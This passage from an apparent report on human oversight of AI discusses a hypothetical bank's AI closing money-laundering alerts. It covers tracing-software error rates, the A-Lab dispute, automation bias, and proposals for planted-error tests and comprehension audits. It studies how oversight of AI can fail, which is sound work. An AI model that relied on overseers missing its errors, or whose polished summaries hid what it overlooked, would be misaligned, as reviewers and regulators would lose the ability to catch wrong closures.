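*Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) makes this comparison for three seized services: BestMixer, which mixed customers' coins to hide where they came from, and the illegal marketplaces Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. Chainalysis had identified between 25% and 95% of the addresses, depending on the service, with fewer than 0.5% false positives.

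Chainalysis is probably right when it links an address to one of these services, but the absence of a link may mean little, since at the lowest coverage it missed three addresses in four. An AI that closes alerts because none of the addresses has a suspicious label would repeat those misses. Lubbertsen and colleagues also found that coverage changed over time, so a bank that wants to learn from later seizures has to save what the software showed on the day of the decision.

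A US court had to assess Chainalysis's Reactor software before these results existed. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running a mixing service called Bitcoin Fog, and part of their evidence came from Reactor. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) lists four factors that US judges consider for expert evidence: whether the technique has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientists accept it.

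The defense argued that Reactor had no peer review and no known error rate. The court admitted the evidence anyway because the factors are flexible. It noted that a person could confirm or challenge a particular result by hand, using the public transaction records and hours of work. This makes each result somewhat like a certificate, though a slow one to check, but being able to check individual results does not show how often the software is wrong. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test*, under official notes added to the evidence rule in 2023, judges should receive an estimate of the error rate where possible.

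Dreid (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Asks Why Gov't Used 'Toxic' Detail In Crypto Trial* that the appeal judges seemed undecided at a hearing in May 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that they have since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough. A bank cannot treat that ruling as a measurement of reliability, because a court decides only whether evidence is good enough for one case.

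Critics of the software argue in MEXC's *Hazy Transparency* (2026) that the three seized services were an easy test because tracing companies already knew about them and could have used them to build their tools. The critics tested a common tracing rule on converted records from ten pools of another mixer, Tornado Cash. The rule assumes that all the addresses paying into one Bitcoin transaction have the same owner. It wrongly included at least 7% of outside addresses and missed at least 18% of the mixer's own. In four pools it did worse than chance, with both error rates above 50%.

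The critics admit that this test is harsh, because they knew the rule's assumption did not hold for Tornado Cash. They tested only one rule, not Chainalysis's complete product, and they had contributed to a legal brief against the company's claims. Their results show that the rule can fail badly, but not how often this happens in real investigations. A fairer test would be to store the software's current labels, wait for police to seize a service that nobody had used to develop the software, and then compare the labels with the service's records.

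### Disputed results from an automated laboratory

Experts who re-examine laboratory measurements can also interpret them differently. In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, announced that their automated laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software identified the products by X-ray diffraction.

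In powder X-ray diffraction, X-rays scatter off a powder and produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how the powder's atoms are arranged. To identify the compound, an analyst adjusts a model of the crystal until the pattern it predicts matches the measured one. A-Lab did this automatically.

In 2024, Leeman and colleagues, a group of chemists and materials scientists, checked A-Lab's claimed products one by one and concluded that it had not discovered any new materials. Some of the predicted patterns matched the measurements poorly. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which similar elements share positions in the crystal at random. The predictions had given each element its own position, which made the compounds look new.

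The A-Lab team replied that they had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and acknowledged that a person could analyze the X-ray patterns better. The dispute was about how to interpret the measurements, and nobody claimed they were fake. A measurement can therefore serve as a certificate only if someone independent of the AI can interpret it.

Leeman and colleagues could reexamine every product because there were only a few dozen. A laboratory that makes thousands could instead test its software with planted samples, such as known compounds in which different elements randomly share positions in the crystal, and count how often the software labels them as new materials.

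### Automation bias, workload and loss of skill

Even a well-designed system depends on people who keep paying attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. People who cannot read the evidence at all may rely on the AI even more than radiologists, who can see everything they need in the image. The experiments on confirmation bias showed that looking for more information does not always help.

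People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants searched pictures for a particular kind of object. They missed 7% of these objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Wrong closures are rarer than that at the bank. A reviewer who spends four minutes on each closed alert reviews 120 in an eight-hour day, and on average fewer than one of them is wrong. With a catch rate of 25%, she finds a real error about once every five working days. If the bank plants four errors a day and tells her afterwards which she missed, she gets regular practice and feedback. The bank has to keep planting them permanently, because a catch rate measured while errors are common does not apply once they become rare again.

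Skills can also fade when AI does most of the work. Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the colon. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop. Bodkin and colleagues also cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help became worse at understanding, reading and debugging code.

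The bank can protect its reviewers' skills by having them investigate some alerts from start to finish without AI. These can be the same alerts it uses for spot checks, so the practice adds little work. Making reviewers feel accountable for their decisions may also help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable checked more and showed less automation bias.

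### Comprehension audits

Planted errors show whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether anyone understands how the work as a whole fits together. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test this at AI laboratories:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to the way a model is trained, and study it without telling the people responsible.
2. They call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram.
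3. For up to about 90 minutes, the people responsible explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has remedied the problem.

At least one person has to understand each important aspect of the work, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers generally cannot. As with spot checks, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces of work gives a 99% chance of finding a failure if a quarter of all work would fail. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits.

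One reason for these audits is the decline in review comments per line of code in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues analyzed code changes from 224 organizations and found that a typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183% between early 2024 and mid-2026. Comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. These figures come from slightly different groups, but together they suggest that a contributor's work gets about as many comments as before, spread over almost three times as much code. This would be expected if reviewers have a fixed amount of time.

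The share of changes that anyone reviewed stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, it fell from about 50% to below 30%, but only to about 40% when the researchers compared the same active projects throughout. Part of the apparent decline therefore came from a shift in which projects were active.

No laboratory has yet tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows whether they work. Auditors who depend on a laboratory for income or access may be reluctant to fail it, as with factory audits. Competition could lead laboratories to weaken the standard. Staff might also take the blame for systems they cannot control, so Bodkin and colleagues want failures to lead to organizational changes rather than discipline.

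People can explain a design well and still miss a defect in it. A laboratory could investigate this by planting errors in the work of teams that pass an audit and teams that fail it, then comparing how many errors each group catches. If the two groups do equally well, passing the audit is poor evidence of effective oversight.

The bank could adapt the method by choosing a closure that a reviewer approved last week. The auditor would ask the reviewer which records show that the customer's income is legitimate, and what would have changed their mind. If the AI's decision came from a pattern across hundreds of features, the reviewer could not honestly explain it. But they should know which data the AI had, which kinds of laundering it tends to miss, and what other checks the bank made.

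### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. The rules for these systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but Cross (2026), in *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%*, gives the current date as December 2, 2027.

The article may not apply to the bank's alerts at all. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, but it makes an exception for detecting financial fraud and does not mention banks' money-laundering checks. Most tools for designing molecules or writing code are probably outside it too. It is still a useful standard, and the bank could meet its main requirements with evidence from tests:

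| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | Evidence the bank could provide |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do | Error rates for each known type of laundering |
| Remain aware of automation bias | How often reviewers accept planted false advice |
| Interpret the output correctly | How often they can name the transfers behind a decision |
| Override the output or stop the system | Records of reopened alerts and a rehearsed shutdown |

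None of this requires anyone to read 10,000 transfers, so a bank can comply even when nobody can read the data. But the article sets no minimum catch rate, and Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify how much overseers must understand. A bank might therefore try to comply by providing a training course and an override button. Cross describes a product that, according to its maker, resolves up to 95% of alerts and produces "audit-ready decisions" with the Act in mind. Such records can help an auditor follow the AI's reasoning, but like any summary, they omit anything the AI overlooked.

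The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, lets banks use AI for decisions about customers, but requires "meaningful human intervention" when they accept or refuse a customer, end the relationship, or change how closely they check the customer. The intervention must ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate, and customers can usually demand an explanation.

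This standard is hard to meet for data that people cannot read. A reviewer with a catch rate of 25% does not ensure that decisions are accurate. The bank could meet the requirement when it ends a relationship because of a payment loop, since a person can check the four transfers and ask the customer about them. Meeting it would be much harder if the only reason were a model's high score. The regulation also does not clearly cover closing an alert, which leaves the customer's position unchanged. A bank could therefore comply and still have nobody look at the 9,500 closures, which include the 60 missed launderers.

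In 2026, US regulators revised their guidance on the risks of banks' models, stating that generative and agentic AI are "not within the scope of this guidance". The guidance could still cover a conventional model that scores customers, but not an AI agent that reads the score and closes the alert. Bodkin and colleagues describe the established practice as documenting each model, keeping a log of important problems and fixing them consistently. The bank should do this for both, because an error by either can leave a money launderer's alert closed.

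Some regulators doubt that a person should be involved in each decision. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider overall accountability more important. At the invented bank, this could mean making one senior manager responsible for the number of wrong closures and giving that manager the power to stop the AI. The manager should get the results of planted-error tests and spot checks directly from the people who carry them out, since the team that runs the AI has an interest in good results.
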